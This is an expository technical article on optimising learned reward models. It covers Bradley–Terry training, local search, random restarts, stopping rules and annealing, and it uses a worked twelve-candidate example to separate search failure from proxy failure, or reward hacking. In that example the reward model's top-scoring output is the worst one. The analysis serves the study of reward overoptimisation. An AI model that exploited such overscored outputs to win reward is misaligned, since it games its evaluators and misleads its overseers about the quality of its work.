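# Local optima and search failure when optimising learned reward models

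## What is being searched, and what counts as failure?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model or an image generator, by estimating how much people would like them. Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. They then use search algorithms to find outputs, or settings of the other system's weights, that score highly.

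Optimising a learned reward model can go wrong in two ways. In search failure, the search stops at an output that no small change improves, although a better output with a higher score exists elsewhere. In proxy failure, the search returns an output because of an undeserved high score, passing over a better output that the reward model scores lower. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking or, for image generators, verifier hacking. More searching can fix search failure but can make proxy failure worse, so anyone with a bad result needs to work out which failure caused it. In what follows, U(x) is the reward model's score for an output x, and V(x) is the true value of x, meaning how good it is by the preferences that the reward model should capture. Higher is better for both.

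### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preference data. A language model that has had some training on good examples writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Repeating this gives M comparisons, each containing a prompt, the better answer and the worse one.

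The labels contain no scores. To get from wins to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace to the matching of players in games. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds it up from strengths. Every answer has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the chance that one answer beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives, for a prompt q and two answers x₁ and x₂,

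P(x₁ beats x₂) = exp U(q, x₁) / [exp U(q, x₁) + exp U(q, x₂)] = σ(U(q, x₁) − U(q, x₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

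−(1/M) Σ log σ(U(q, winner) − U(q, loser)),

with the sum running over the M comparisons. A pair that the network ranks the right way round by 2 points contributes 0.13 to the sum. The same 2 points the wrong way round contribute 2.13, so wrongly ranked pairs pull hardest on the weights. The network itself is typically a language model with one small extra layer, which reads the model's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs a single number.

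*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same formula to pairs of images for a single text prompt. It distinguishes pointwise reward models, which score an image alone, from pairwise ones, which need a reference image for comparison. The searches discussed here rely on pointwise scores because they have to rank candidates that labellers never compared.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this arbitrary offset as a constant C(q) for each prompt, which the comparisons cannot determine. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if the scores have different zero points.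 They therefore added a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead shifted each reward model's scores after training so that the initial language model's answers score 0 on average.

The constant does not affect a search among answers to one prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally, but it does matter when comparing answers to different prompts. A poem that scores 9 is not necessarily a better answer than tax advice that scores 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and what happens when someone uses it, and should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

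*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes that people's preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, that only differences in that number matter, and that it doesn't matter who does the labelling. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Writing V(x) as one number assumes, for convenience, at least that preferences are not circular. V also can't be observed directly, so Gao and colleagues used a large, fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models, and it could then score the outputs found by searching against a smaller model.

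### Four things to search over

The simplest search space is the set of complete responses to a prompt. Best-of-n, as Eisenstein and colleagues define it, draws n responses from a language model, which serves as the start distribution, and returns the one with the highest score. It does not revise responses after drawing them.

A search can also work inside a response, on its tokens (the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text). One option is to treat a text of fixed length as a row of slots and change one slot at a time. *A Novel Surrogate-assisted Evolutionary Algorithm Applied to Partition-based Ensemble Learning* (Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2021) describes a local search of this kind, although its slots hold assignments of data to groups, not words. The algorithm goes through the slots in random order, gives each one the value that scores best, and repeats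 until a full pass changes nothing. Then it starts again from a new random setting. This takes a lot of computation for text, since a single pass over 100 slots with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about five million score evaluations, most of them on sentences that the swap had broken.

The alternative is to write from left to right and keep the promising beginnings, which requires scores for unfinished text. Lambert describes two kinds of network that supply them: outcome reward models, which estimate at every token how likely the final answer is to be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Both need correctness labels. A result in *From r to Q* (2024) implies that comparisons between finished responses would not be enough. We can assign an arbitrary number Φ to each unfinished text, set Φ to zero for complete text, and add to each token's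 reward the change in Φ that the token causes. Over a whole response, these changes sum to minus the starting value of Φ, which is the same for all responses to the same prompt. Comparisons between finished responses therefore stay the same, but the token with the highest reward at a given point may change, in which case a greedy search would write a different text.

A third search space is the starting noise of an image generator. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. If the steps are deterministic, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so choosing a noise determines the image. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) sets up the search this way, with a "verifier" as the reward model. Its simplest algorithm is best-of-n, which draws noises at random and keeps the one whose image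 scores best. Noise is convenient to search because there is a natural distance between noises. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (2025), which generates audio, defines the neighbours of a noise as the points at a chosen distance λ from it.

The last space consists of the generator's weights. Each candidate is a language model, and its score is the average U of the answers it writes. Because text is made of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the score through the generated text. They use reinforcement learning instead, which estimates a helpful change to the weights from a batch of scored answers. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective as the average of U minus β·D, where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved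 from the one it started with, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

### Climbing, basins and restarts

All local search depends on a rule for which candidates count as neighbours. *Iterated Local Search* (Lourenço, Martin and Stützle) calls this rule the essential ingredient, because without it there is no way to step from one candidate to a better one. The rule turns the set of candidates into a landscape, where each candidate is a place and its score is the height of the ground there. *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) attributes this picture to the geneticist Sewall Wright.

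An invented example with twelve candidates in a row illustrates the remaining terms. Each candidate's neighbours are the ones next to it, so candidates 1 and 12 have one neighbour each and the others have two.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score U | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| True value V | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
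| Climb ends at | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

U and V differ by at most 2 points for every candidate except candidate 10, where the reward model gives its highest score to the worst candidate in the row.

The bottom line of the table comes from steepest ascent. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) gives the standard steps: score all the neighbours, move to the best one if it beats the current candidate, and otherwise stop. From candidate 1, the climb passes through 2 and 3 and stops at 4, because candidate 5 scores lower. Both neighbours of candidate 9 score higher than it does, so the climb moves to the better one, candidate 10.

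A local optimum is a candidate that no neighbour outscores, and the row has three, at 4, 8 and 10. *The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins* (2008) requires a local optimum to score strictly higher than each of its neighbours. The two definitions differ only when neighbours tie, and none do here. Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the neighbour rule as much as on the scores. If neighbours included candidates two places away, candidate 10 would be a neighbour of candidate 8, and 8 would no longer be a local optimum.

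The basin of attraction of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which the search ends at that optimum. Candidates 1 to 6 lead to the optimum at 4, candidates 7 and 8 to the one at 8, and candidates 9 to 12 to the one at 10. The basin mass b is the probability that one draw from the start distribution lands in the basin. If all twelve candidates are equally likely starts, the masses are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If the start distribution produced only candidates 1 to 6, the first basin would have mass 1, and the search would never reach the high score at candidate 10.

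Many searches include some randomness in the climb itself, for example by picking at random among the neighbours that score higher. For such climbs, *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* (2012) gives each starting point a probability of ending at each local optimum, and adds up these probabilities across starting points to get the size of each optimum's basin. In the row, only candidates 7 and 9 have a higher-scoring neighbour on both sides. If a coin toss decides the direction at each of them, the masses become 13/24 for candidate 4, 1/6 for candidate 8 and 7/24 for candidate 10. The worst candidate is now a less likely result than before, although the landscape hasn't changed.

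The common local method for searching over noise is called zero-order search. It starts from one noise, the pivot, samples some neighbours, scores the images they lead to and makes the best-scoring noise the new pivot. Papers differ on whether the old pivot competes with the sampled neighbours, which affects where the search can stop. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) it does, so the score can never fall. The pseudocode in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) takes the best of the new samples even if the old pivot scored higher. This lets the search leave a local optimum, but it can also lose a good candidate unless the programmer stores it separately. Both versions sample only a few of the infinitely many neighbours, so a run that stops improving may have missed better neighbours rather than reached a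 local optimum.

A random restart is a new climb from an independent starting point, and the search returns the best-scoring result of k such climbs. Best-of-n is the same procedure without the climbing. Lourenço and colleagues, who write about minimising rather than maximising, call random restart the simplest way to improve on a single local search. They argue that climbing is normally far better than plain sampling for finding extreme scores, because local optima as a group score much better than candidates in general. In the row, a random candidate scores 3.5 on average, while the end of a climb scores about 6.7. A climb takes more evaluations than a single draw, though. Starting from candidate 1, it has to score five candidates before it can stop at candidate 4, and best-of-n gets five independent draws for the same number of evaluations.

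### Splitting the loss

Let x* be the candidate with the highest true value and x′ the candidate that the search returns. The loss is V(x*) − V(x′). Adding and subtracting the two scores turns it into three parts:

V(x*) − V(x′) = [V(x*) − U(x*)] + [U(x*) − U(x′)] + [U(x′) − V(x′)].

The term V(x*) − U(x*) is how much too low the reward model scores the best candidate. The search gap, U(x*) − U(x′), is how much higher the reward model scores the best candidate than the returned one. The term U(x′) − V(x′) is how much too high it scores the returned candidate. The identity holds for any U and V because the U terms cancel. In the row, x* is candidate 4.

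| Returned | Underscoring of candidate 4 | Search gap | Overscoring of the returned candidate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Candidate 10 | 0 | −3 | 13 | 10 |

Returning candidate 8 is a search failure because the climb never reached candidate 4, which is better and which the reward model scores higher. This failure accounts for 2 of the 3 points lost. The remaining point comes from the reward model, which underestimates how much better candidate 4 is.

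At candidate 10 the search gap is negative. No candidate in the row scores higher, so the search has completely succeeded at maximising U, and the loss of 10 is due to proxy failure alone. Lambert lists similar errors when discussing what goes wrong in trained chat models: a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences, one that has overfitted its training data, and imperfect optimisation of the language model. In the split, the two reward-model errors go into the underscoring and overscoring terms, and imperfect optimisation goes into the search gap.

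A search that returns candidate 4 fails by the usual definition in optimisation, because it misses the highest score in the row. It does not fail by the definition used here, because the candidate it missed is worse. A stronger search would not have helped the run that stopped at candidate 8. Given enough restarts, that search returns candidate 10, and the loss rises from 3 to 10. Letting neighbours lie two places away removes the local optimum at 8, but it also raises the chance that a single climb ends at candidate 10 from 4/12 to 5/12.

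The search gap compares the returned candidate only with x*, so it can hide a search failure. Suppose the reward model gave candidate 4 a score of 3 instead of 6, and the search again returned candidate 8. The split would be 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the negative search gap would point to proxy failure. But candidate 5 is also truly better than candidate 8, and the reward model scores it higher, 5 to 4. Both failures have therefore happened, because the reward model scored the best candidate too low and the search missed the next best.

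The constant that comparisons leave undetermined in U does not affect the total. Adding 10 to every score, for example, lowers candidate 8's underscoring term to −10 and raises its overscoring term to 11, but leaves the search gap at 2. The two error terms therefore have no meaning individually until someone fixes a zero point, but their sum is 1 for candidate 8 and 13 for candidate 10 whatever the constant.

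Doubling every score, by contrast, changes the split for candidate 8 to −6 + 4 + 5 = 3. The search gap is now larger than the whole loss, although the search returned the same candidate and the loss is unchanged. Saying that "two thirds of the loss is search failure" therefore makes sense only when U and V share a unit. Bradley–Terry training provides one in principle, because a lead of 1 point is supposed to mean a 73% chance of winning, but it does so reliably only if the labels reflect how often people disagree. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment did not, because the response the gold model scored higher won every comparison, however narrow its lead. Gao and colleagues had to rescale the trained models' scores afterwards to bring their predicted probabilities into line with the gold model's.

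The sign of the search gap is more robust, because it survives any change to the scale of U, linear or not, that keeps the candidates in the same order. Sun and Shen make a similar point about training: a reward model meant for optimisation only needs to get the order right. This holds for steepest ascent and best-of-n, which only compare scores and so return the same candidate on any such scale. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the exception because it weighs the score against β·D. Doubling U therefore has the same effect as halving β, and the search moves further from where it started.

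## What do random restarts guarantee?

Keeping the best of many independent attempts comes with one guarantee that needs no knowledge of the reward model or the search space. Suppose we rank everything the start distribution can produce by its score U, and let the top fraction q be the highest-ranked part, which a single draw hits with probability q. One draw misses that part with probability 1 − q, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The best of n draws therefore lies in the top fraction q with probability

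1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 299 independent random draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in the top 1%. Reaching the top 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 draws, about ten times as many, because the target is ten times smaller. De Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, reports that a rule by Corominas for fixing the number of restarts in advance, which uses the same arithmetic, also gives 299.

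The guarantee concerns a result's rank within the start distribution, so a high-ranking result can still have a low score. If a language model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, nearly all of the top 1% of its attempts are incorrect, and 299 draws will most likely return one of those incorrect proofs. The ranking also uses only U. In the row of twelve candidates from the previous section, candidate 10 has the highest score but the lowest true value.

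The guarantee for random draws also holds for climbs from random starts. De Amorim proves that the results of independent runs are independent draws from one distribution if the starts are all chosen in the same way and every run then follows the same fixed procedure. The best of 299 climbs is therefore in the top 1% of climb results with 95% confidence. This is usually a higher standard than the top 1% of random draws, because local optima tend to score well above ordinary candidates.

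### Reaching one particular optimum

A restart reaches a given local optimum if its starting point falls in that optimum's basin, which happens with probability b. So k restarts reach the optimum at least once with probability 1 − (1 − b)^k. Candidate 10 has b = 1/3 under steepest ascent, so 5 restarts find it with probability 0.87 and 12 with probability 0.99.

To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, a search needs k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − b) restarts, where b is the basin mass. For small b this is close to ln(1/δ)/b, so halving the basin mass roughly doubles the number of restarts needed.

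| Basin mass b | Restarts for 95% | Restarts for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 12 |
| 1/10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1/100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1/1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

A large space can easily have basins as small as the last one. If a climb reaches the best optimum only when 20 two-way choices in its random start are all correct, b is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

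The formula holds only if b is above zero and the restarts are independent. *4.7 Local Search*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info, notes that random restarts turn any algorithm that sometimes finds a solution into one that always finds it, given enough time. It also says this analysis does not cover partial restarts, which re-randomise only some of the variables.

In the row, a steepest-ascent climb scores four candidates on average, while a random draw scores one. Reaching candidate 10 takes three climbs on average, or twelve evaluations, and drawing at random until candidate 10 turns up also takes twelve on average. Climbing saves no evaluations here because candidate 10's basin contains only four candidates. It would save many if the basin were thousands of times larger than its optimum and the climbs stayed short.

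More restarts make the search more likely to return candidate 10, so the average true value of the returned candidate falls from 2.2 after one climb to −2.7 after 5 and −3.9 after 12.

### Deciding when to stop

Nobody knows b for the best optimum of a real reward model, since measuring it would require finding that optimum first. A searcher does have a record of where the climbs so far have ended.

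De Amorim derives one bound that can be computed before the search begins. At that point, each of the first k climbs is equally likely to be the best of the k, so the chance that climb number k sets a new record is at most 1/k, and lower if climbs can tie. Adding these chances gives at most about 5 records on average in the first 100 climbs, counting the first climb as a record. After k climbs, the total number of climbs must grow to more than 2.7 times k before one more record is due on average. The bound does not limit how large the records are.

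The Good–Turing estimate does use the record. It estimates the unseen basin mass, meaning the probability that the next climb ends at an optimum that no earlier climb has reached, as

(number of optima reached exactly once) / k.

Hsu (2025) explains the reasoning behind this estimate in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*. Any one of the k results would have been new to someone who had seen only the others exactly when its optimum appears once in the record. The estimate is therefore the share of results that would have been new in this sense.

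Suppose 100 climbs end at seven different optima, with counts of 60, 25, 8, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Three optima were reached only once, so the estimated probability that another climb would end at a new optimum is 3/100, or 3%.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (1987), start from prior beliefs instead. They treat every possible number of local optima as equally likely beforehand, and, for a given number, every division of the basin mass among them as equally likely. After k climbs that have found w different optima, their formulas give

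expected number of optima = w(k − 1)/(k − w − 2),

expected unseen mass = w(w + 1)/(k(k − 1)).

With k = 100 and w = 7, the expected number of optima is 7.6 and the expected unseen mass is 0.6%, a fifth of the Good–Turing figure for the same climbs. The estimates differ because the Bayesian formulas use only w and k, so they would give the same answer if each of the seven optima had turned up about 14 times. The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on the three optima that appeared only once. Both methods work with any distribution of starting points, including one produced by a pretrained generator.

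Boender and Rinnooy Kan's simplest stopping rule ends the search once the expected number of optima rounds to the number found. If the search has found w optima, this takes slightly more than 2w² climbs, which is 121 for seven optima and about two million for a thousand. For this reason *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) considers such rules inefficient on functions with many optima. They can also end a search too soon. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) describes a crystal problem with six optima. Under the rule, a search that has found all six must continue to 92 climbs, but about a third of searches would end before finding them all.

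Boender and Rinnooy Kan also built stopping rules that weigh the computation needed for another climb against the expected loss from missing an optimum. They tested four of these rules on seven standard functions with between 2 and 10 optima. On the function with 10 optima, three rules stopped too early and the fourth ran for twice as long as necessary.

De Amorim's own rule combines the 1/k bound, the Good–Turing estimate and a third bound based on how often the current best result has recurred. It stops the restarts once the smallest of the three falls below half the user's tolerance. He tested it on k-means++, an algorithm that sorts data into groups and often gets stuck on poor ones. Over 34 data sets, with a tolerance of 5%, the rule used a median of 32 restarts and came within a median of 0.002% of the best result any compared method found.

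That is a good trade-off for k-means++, where one more restart seldom improved the result much. But at this tolerance the rule never allows more than 40 restarts, because 1/40 is half of 5%, and 40 restarts have only a 33% chance of reaching an optimum with a basin mass of 1%. The rule can also stop much earlier. De Amorim warns that the Good–Turing estimate is unreliable when there are few restarts, yet the rule uses the smallest of three numbers, so a misleading estimate can end the search by itself. If the first six climbs in the row ended at candidates 4, 4, 8, 4, 8 and 4, no optimum would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be zero and the search would stop without reaching candidate 10.

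When every restart ends at the same optimum, that optimum probably has a large basin, but others may still exist. Nehzati and Cussen (2026), in *Inference From Random Restarts*, calculate how likely each is. If all values of the optimum's basin mass (the chance that a random start leads to it) are equally likely beforehand, 100 identical results make it 99.4% probable that the basin mass is above 0.95, but only 64% probable that it is above 0.99. The probability that the basin is smaller than a given size falls exponentially with the number of restarts. The probability that another optimum exists falls much more slowly, because an optimum with a tiny basin is easy to miss. If a single optimum and a uniform spread of basin masses are equally likely at the start, 100 identical results still leave about a 1% chance that there is more than one optimum, and halving that chance takes another 100.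 Nehzati and Cussen mention a case from economics in which an early study always reached the same solution from different starting points, but a later study of a closely related model found up to nine.

### How high could the missed optimum be?

None of these estimates bounds the score of the optima the search has missed. In the row, raising candidate 10's score from 9 to 9,000 changes no basin, so climbs would end at each optimum as often as before, and the search's record would look the same until a climb reached candidate 10. If the estimated unseen mass is 1%, a missed optimum could therefore be barely better than the best so far, or vastly better. Ruling out the second case requires knowing something about U, such as a maximum possible score or a limit on how fast the score can change between neighbours.

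Knowing the unseen mass also doesn't reveal how it is divided among the missing basins. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that the same mass could belong to one moderately common category or to a great many very rare ones. If a single missing basin held an unseen mass of 1%, finding it with 95% confidence would take 299 further restarts. If the same 1% were split evenly among 1,000 basins, finding a particular one with the same confidence would take about 300,000.

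*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) discusses the "rule of three", which bounds the mass of a single unseen basin. If k restarts have all missed a basin chosen in advance, one can be 95% confident that its mass is below about 3/k. After 100 restarts the bound is 3%, but it has to rise to 9.9% to hold for all of 1,000 possible basins at once.

The estimates may be of little use in very large search spaces, because two climbs through long texts may almost never end at the same text. If 100 climbs reach 100 different optima, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 100%, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas do not apply, because they need at least three more climbs than optima. The searcher learns that nearly everything remains unseen, but not whether any of it is worth finding. Even a reliable estimate would only measure how much of U's landscape is left to explore,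 and it would count candidate 10 as a discovery like any other.

### One long search instead of many short ones

A restart throws away the progress of the previous climb. Simulated annealing instead runs a single search that can leave a local optimum. At each step, it picks a random neighbour and moves there if the neighbour scores at least as high. If the neighbour scores d points lower, the search still moves with probability exp(−d/T), where the programmer gradually lowers the "temperature" T. Early on, the search accepts large drops, and later it behaves almost like an ordinary climb.

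Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved exactly how slowly the temperature has to fall. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest drop in score that the search must accept on the way to a higher-scoring candidate, and d* is the largest depth among the local optima that are not the highest. The result assumes a finite set of candidates, a symmetric neighbour rule that connects all of them, and a temperature Tₜ that falls steadily to zero as the step number t grows. The probability of being at a highest-scoring candidate then tends to 1 if and only if the sum of exp(−d*/Tₜ) over all steps is infinite. The schedule Tₜ = c/ln(t + 1) satisfies this condition if and only if c is at least d*.

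In the row, moving from candidate 8 to candidate 10 requires a drop of 1 point, and leaving candidate 4 requires a drop from 6 to 2, so d*, the larger of the two drops, is 4. With c = 4, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 3,000 steps, and the search then still accepts a drop of 1 point 14% of the time. The temperature reaches 0.25 after about nine million steps, whereas scoring all twelve candidates would take only twelve evaluations. Practitioners usually cool much faster, for example by multiplying T by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, and Hajek's theorem implies that the search can then stay stuck permanently.

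With a reward model, d* is unknown and depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles d*, so a schedule that is slow enough for one reward model may be too fast for another that ranks the candidates in the same order. If the schedule is slow enough, the search in the row ends at candidate 10, which has the lowest true value, with a probability approaching 1.

### How long should each climb run?

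The restart formula assumes that every climb finishes. Some randomised searches either succeed quickly or run for a very long time, so it is faster on average to stop them early and restart. For example, if a search succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes a million steps, letting it run takes about 900,000 steps on average, while restarting it after every 10 steps takes an average of 100.

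Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose running time is random but whose answer is always correct. If the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to restart after the same number of steps every time. If it is unknown, they recommend runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where a run of twice the length follows every two runs of the same length. If the best fixed policy would take L steps on average, this schedule takes at most a constant multiple of L ln L steps for large L. No schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on that by more than a constant factor in general.

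The theorem applies only if the search can detect success. A program searching for a password can check whether each guess is correct, but a search for the highest score has no equivalent check, since finding a score of 9 doesn't show whether a 10 exists. Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019) remark in *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* that theory has less to offer on restarts for optimisation. Setting a target, such as any response with U above 8, and stopping at the first response that meets it restores the guarantee. The search can then detect a high score, but it can detect a good response only if U and V agree above the target, or if something other than the reward model, such as a proof checker, can confirm success.

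Theodosopoulos's *Some Remarks on the Optimal Level of Randomization in Global Optimization* compares searches that restart only at a local optimum with searches that may jump to a random new start at any step. If the landscape has a deep enough trap, so that climbs to an inferior optimum are long, jumping at some fixed rate converges at least as fast in the long run as restarting only at local optima, but choosing that rate requires knowing the landscape.

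Climbs can be extremely long even when every step goes up. To study this, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, defined PLS, the class of local search problems in which a computer can quickly produce a starting candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for finding a local optimum in it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method. In one of their PLS-complete problems, a logic circuit turns a string of bits into a number, and the search tries to increase that number by flipping one bit at a time. For some circuits and starting strings, the number of uphill steps grows exponentially with the number of bits.

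A reward model running on a computer is also a circuit that turns bits into a number, so no general theorem guarantees that climbs on it will be short. But this is a worst-case result about circuits that may be designed to be difficult, and there is no reason to expect training to produce one. Requiring a minimum gain per step also limits the length of a climb. If scores span 20 points and each step must gain at least 0.01, no climb can take more than 2,000 steps. The search may stop slightly short of a local optimum, but this does not always lower the true value. A climb from candidate 12 that ran out of time at candidate 11 would return a true value of 0 instead of −4.

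### Does no free lunch rule out a good search method?

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective. The theorem assumes finite sets of candidates and scores, gives each assignment of scores to candidates equal weight, and compares algorithms by the scores they have found after evaluating the same number of distinct candidates. With twelve candidates and whole-number scores from 1 to 9, there are about 282 billion possible objectives. Averaged over all of them, steepest ascent with restarts, a method that walks downhill, and scoring the candidates in random order all perform equally well.

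This is because the scores seen so far don't help predict the rest in this average. For every objective in which a high-scoring candidate has a high-scoring neighbour, the average also includes objectives with the same scores so far that, between them, give that neighbour every other possible score.

A developer searches one trained network, not a random draw from all possible objectives. A reward model with 6 billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2 to the power of 96 billion different score functions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Even if each text could only score 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible objectives. Networks of this size can therefore compute almost none of the objectives in Wolpert and Macready's average.

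This means only that the theorem gives no reason to expect climbing to fail on a trained reward model. Climbing could still work badly, because a small class of objectives could be an unfavourable one. Its success depends on whether neighbouring candidates have related scores, as Aleti and colleagues argue they do in most practical problems, and whether the basins of high optima are large enough for random restarts to hit. On an easy landscape, climbing would find high values of U quickly, whether or not the candidates deserved them.

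## What must the landscape be like for restarts to help?

Random restarts find a high-scoring optimum quickly only if its basin is large enough for a random start to land in. The starting points must also differ, the climbs must end at different heights, and the slopes must lead towards high scores. If any of these conditions isn't met, thousands of restarts may do little better than a single climb.

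### Do good optima have large basins?

Researchers often use NK landscapes to study how basin mass depends on a landscape's shape. These are artificial problems small enough for a computer to check every candidate. A candidate is a string of N bits, and its score is the average of N contributions, one for each bit. Each contribution depends on the values of its own bit and K others, and is read from a table of random numbers.

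If K = 0, the best setting of each bit doesn't depend on the others, so there is one optimum and every climb reaches it. Raising K makes the landscape more rugged, because flipping one bit changes more of the contributions. With N = 18 and K = 4, a flip replaces 5 of the 18 contributions on average, and neighbours' scores have a correlation of 0.72. With K = 17, a flip replaces all 18, so neighbours' scores are unrelated. Each string then has a 1/19 chance of scoring higher than all 18 of its neighbours, so about 13,800 of the 262,144 strings are local optima.

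Ochoa and colleagues found that the share of the space occupied by the highest optimum's basin shrinks roughly exponentially as ruggedness increases. Within a single landscape, though, higher optima tend to have larger basins, and in *The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins*, basin size grew exponentially with height. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* concludes that a climb is more likely, on average, to end at the highest optimum than at any other particular one. This advantage may be too small to help much in practice. If one of 13,800 optima has a basin 20 times the average size, that basin still covers only 0.14% of the space, and a 95% chance of reaching the optimum requires about 2,100 restarts.

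*Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) found that an optimum's height predicts its basin size less well in versions of the model where many neighbouring strings have equal scores. These versions also have fewer and larger basins, which makes each one easier for a restart to land in.

A reward model's landscape need not resemble an NK landscape. In the row of twelve candidates, candidate 10 is the highest optimum, but its basin holds four candidates and candidate 4's holds six. Bradley–Terry training does not prevent narrow peaks, because its loss depends only on the scores of answers that appear in the comparisons, and a high peak elsewhere in the space could have a basin of any size.

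### Are the starting points different enough?

Basin mass depends on the start distribution as well as the landscape, and independent draws can be very similar. Suppose a language model begins 99.9% of its answers to a prompt with the same approach, and the best answer needs a different one. A thousand independent draws would contain one alternative on average, and 37% of the time they would contain none. Sampling more randomly would add variety, but it would also produce worse starting points and longer climbs.

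The choice of starting points is even narrower for searches over model weights. Developers usually begin every reinforcement-learning run from the same pretrained weights, so two runs with different random seeds differ only in which answers they sample. If one run stalls near its starting point, the others will probably stall there too.

Some methods deliberately use earlier results to choose where to restart, so the restarts are no longer independent. Baluja (2017), in *Deep Learning for Explicitly Modeling Optimization Landscapes*, trained a neural network to predict scores, using candidates the search had already evaluated. He then adjusted the network's inputs to raise its predicted score and started the next climb from the best candidate this produced. The climb was still necessary because predicted and actual scores differed. Starts chosen this way may be much better than random ones,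 but the restart formula no longer applies to them. If the network wrongly predicts low scores for a region the search has never visited, the search may keep avoiding it.

### Do climbs end at different heights?

Keeping the best of k climbs only helps if some climbs end at much better solutions than others. Lourenço and colleagues argue that this condition fails on large problems. They cite experiments and general arguments that, as a typical problem grows, the average local optimum stays a fixed percentage worse than the best possible solution, while the spread around that average shrinks towards zero in percentage terms. Many much better solutions still exist, but a random restart becomes less and less likely to reach one.

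Suppose a score is the sum of d independent parts, each normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The total has mean d and standard deviation √d, and the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

| Parts d | Mean total | Standard deviation | Best of 1,000 draws | Gain over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 132 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,324 | 3% |

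The gain is small for large d because a random draw changes all the parts at once, and high values in some parts mostly cancel out low values in others. A local search can redraw one part at a time and keep the new value only if the total rises. After one attempt at each part, every part is the better of two draws, and the total averages 56% above the mean, however large d is.

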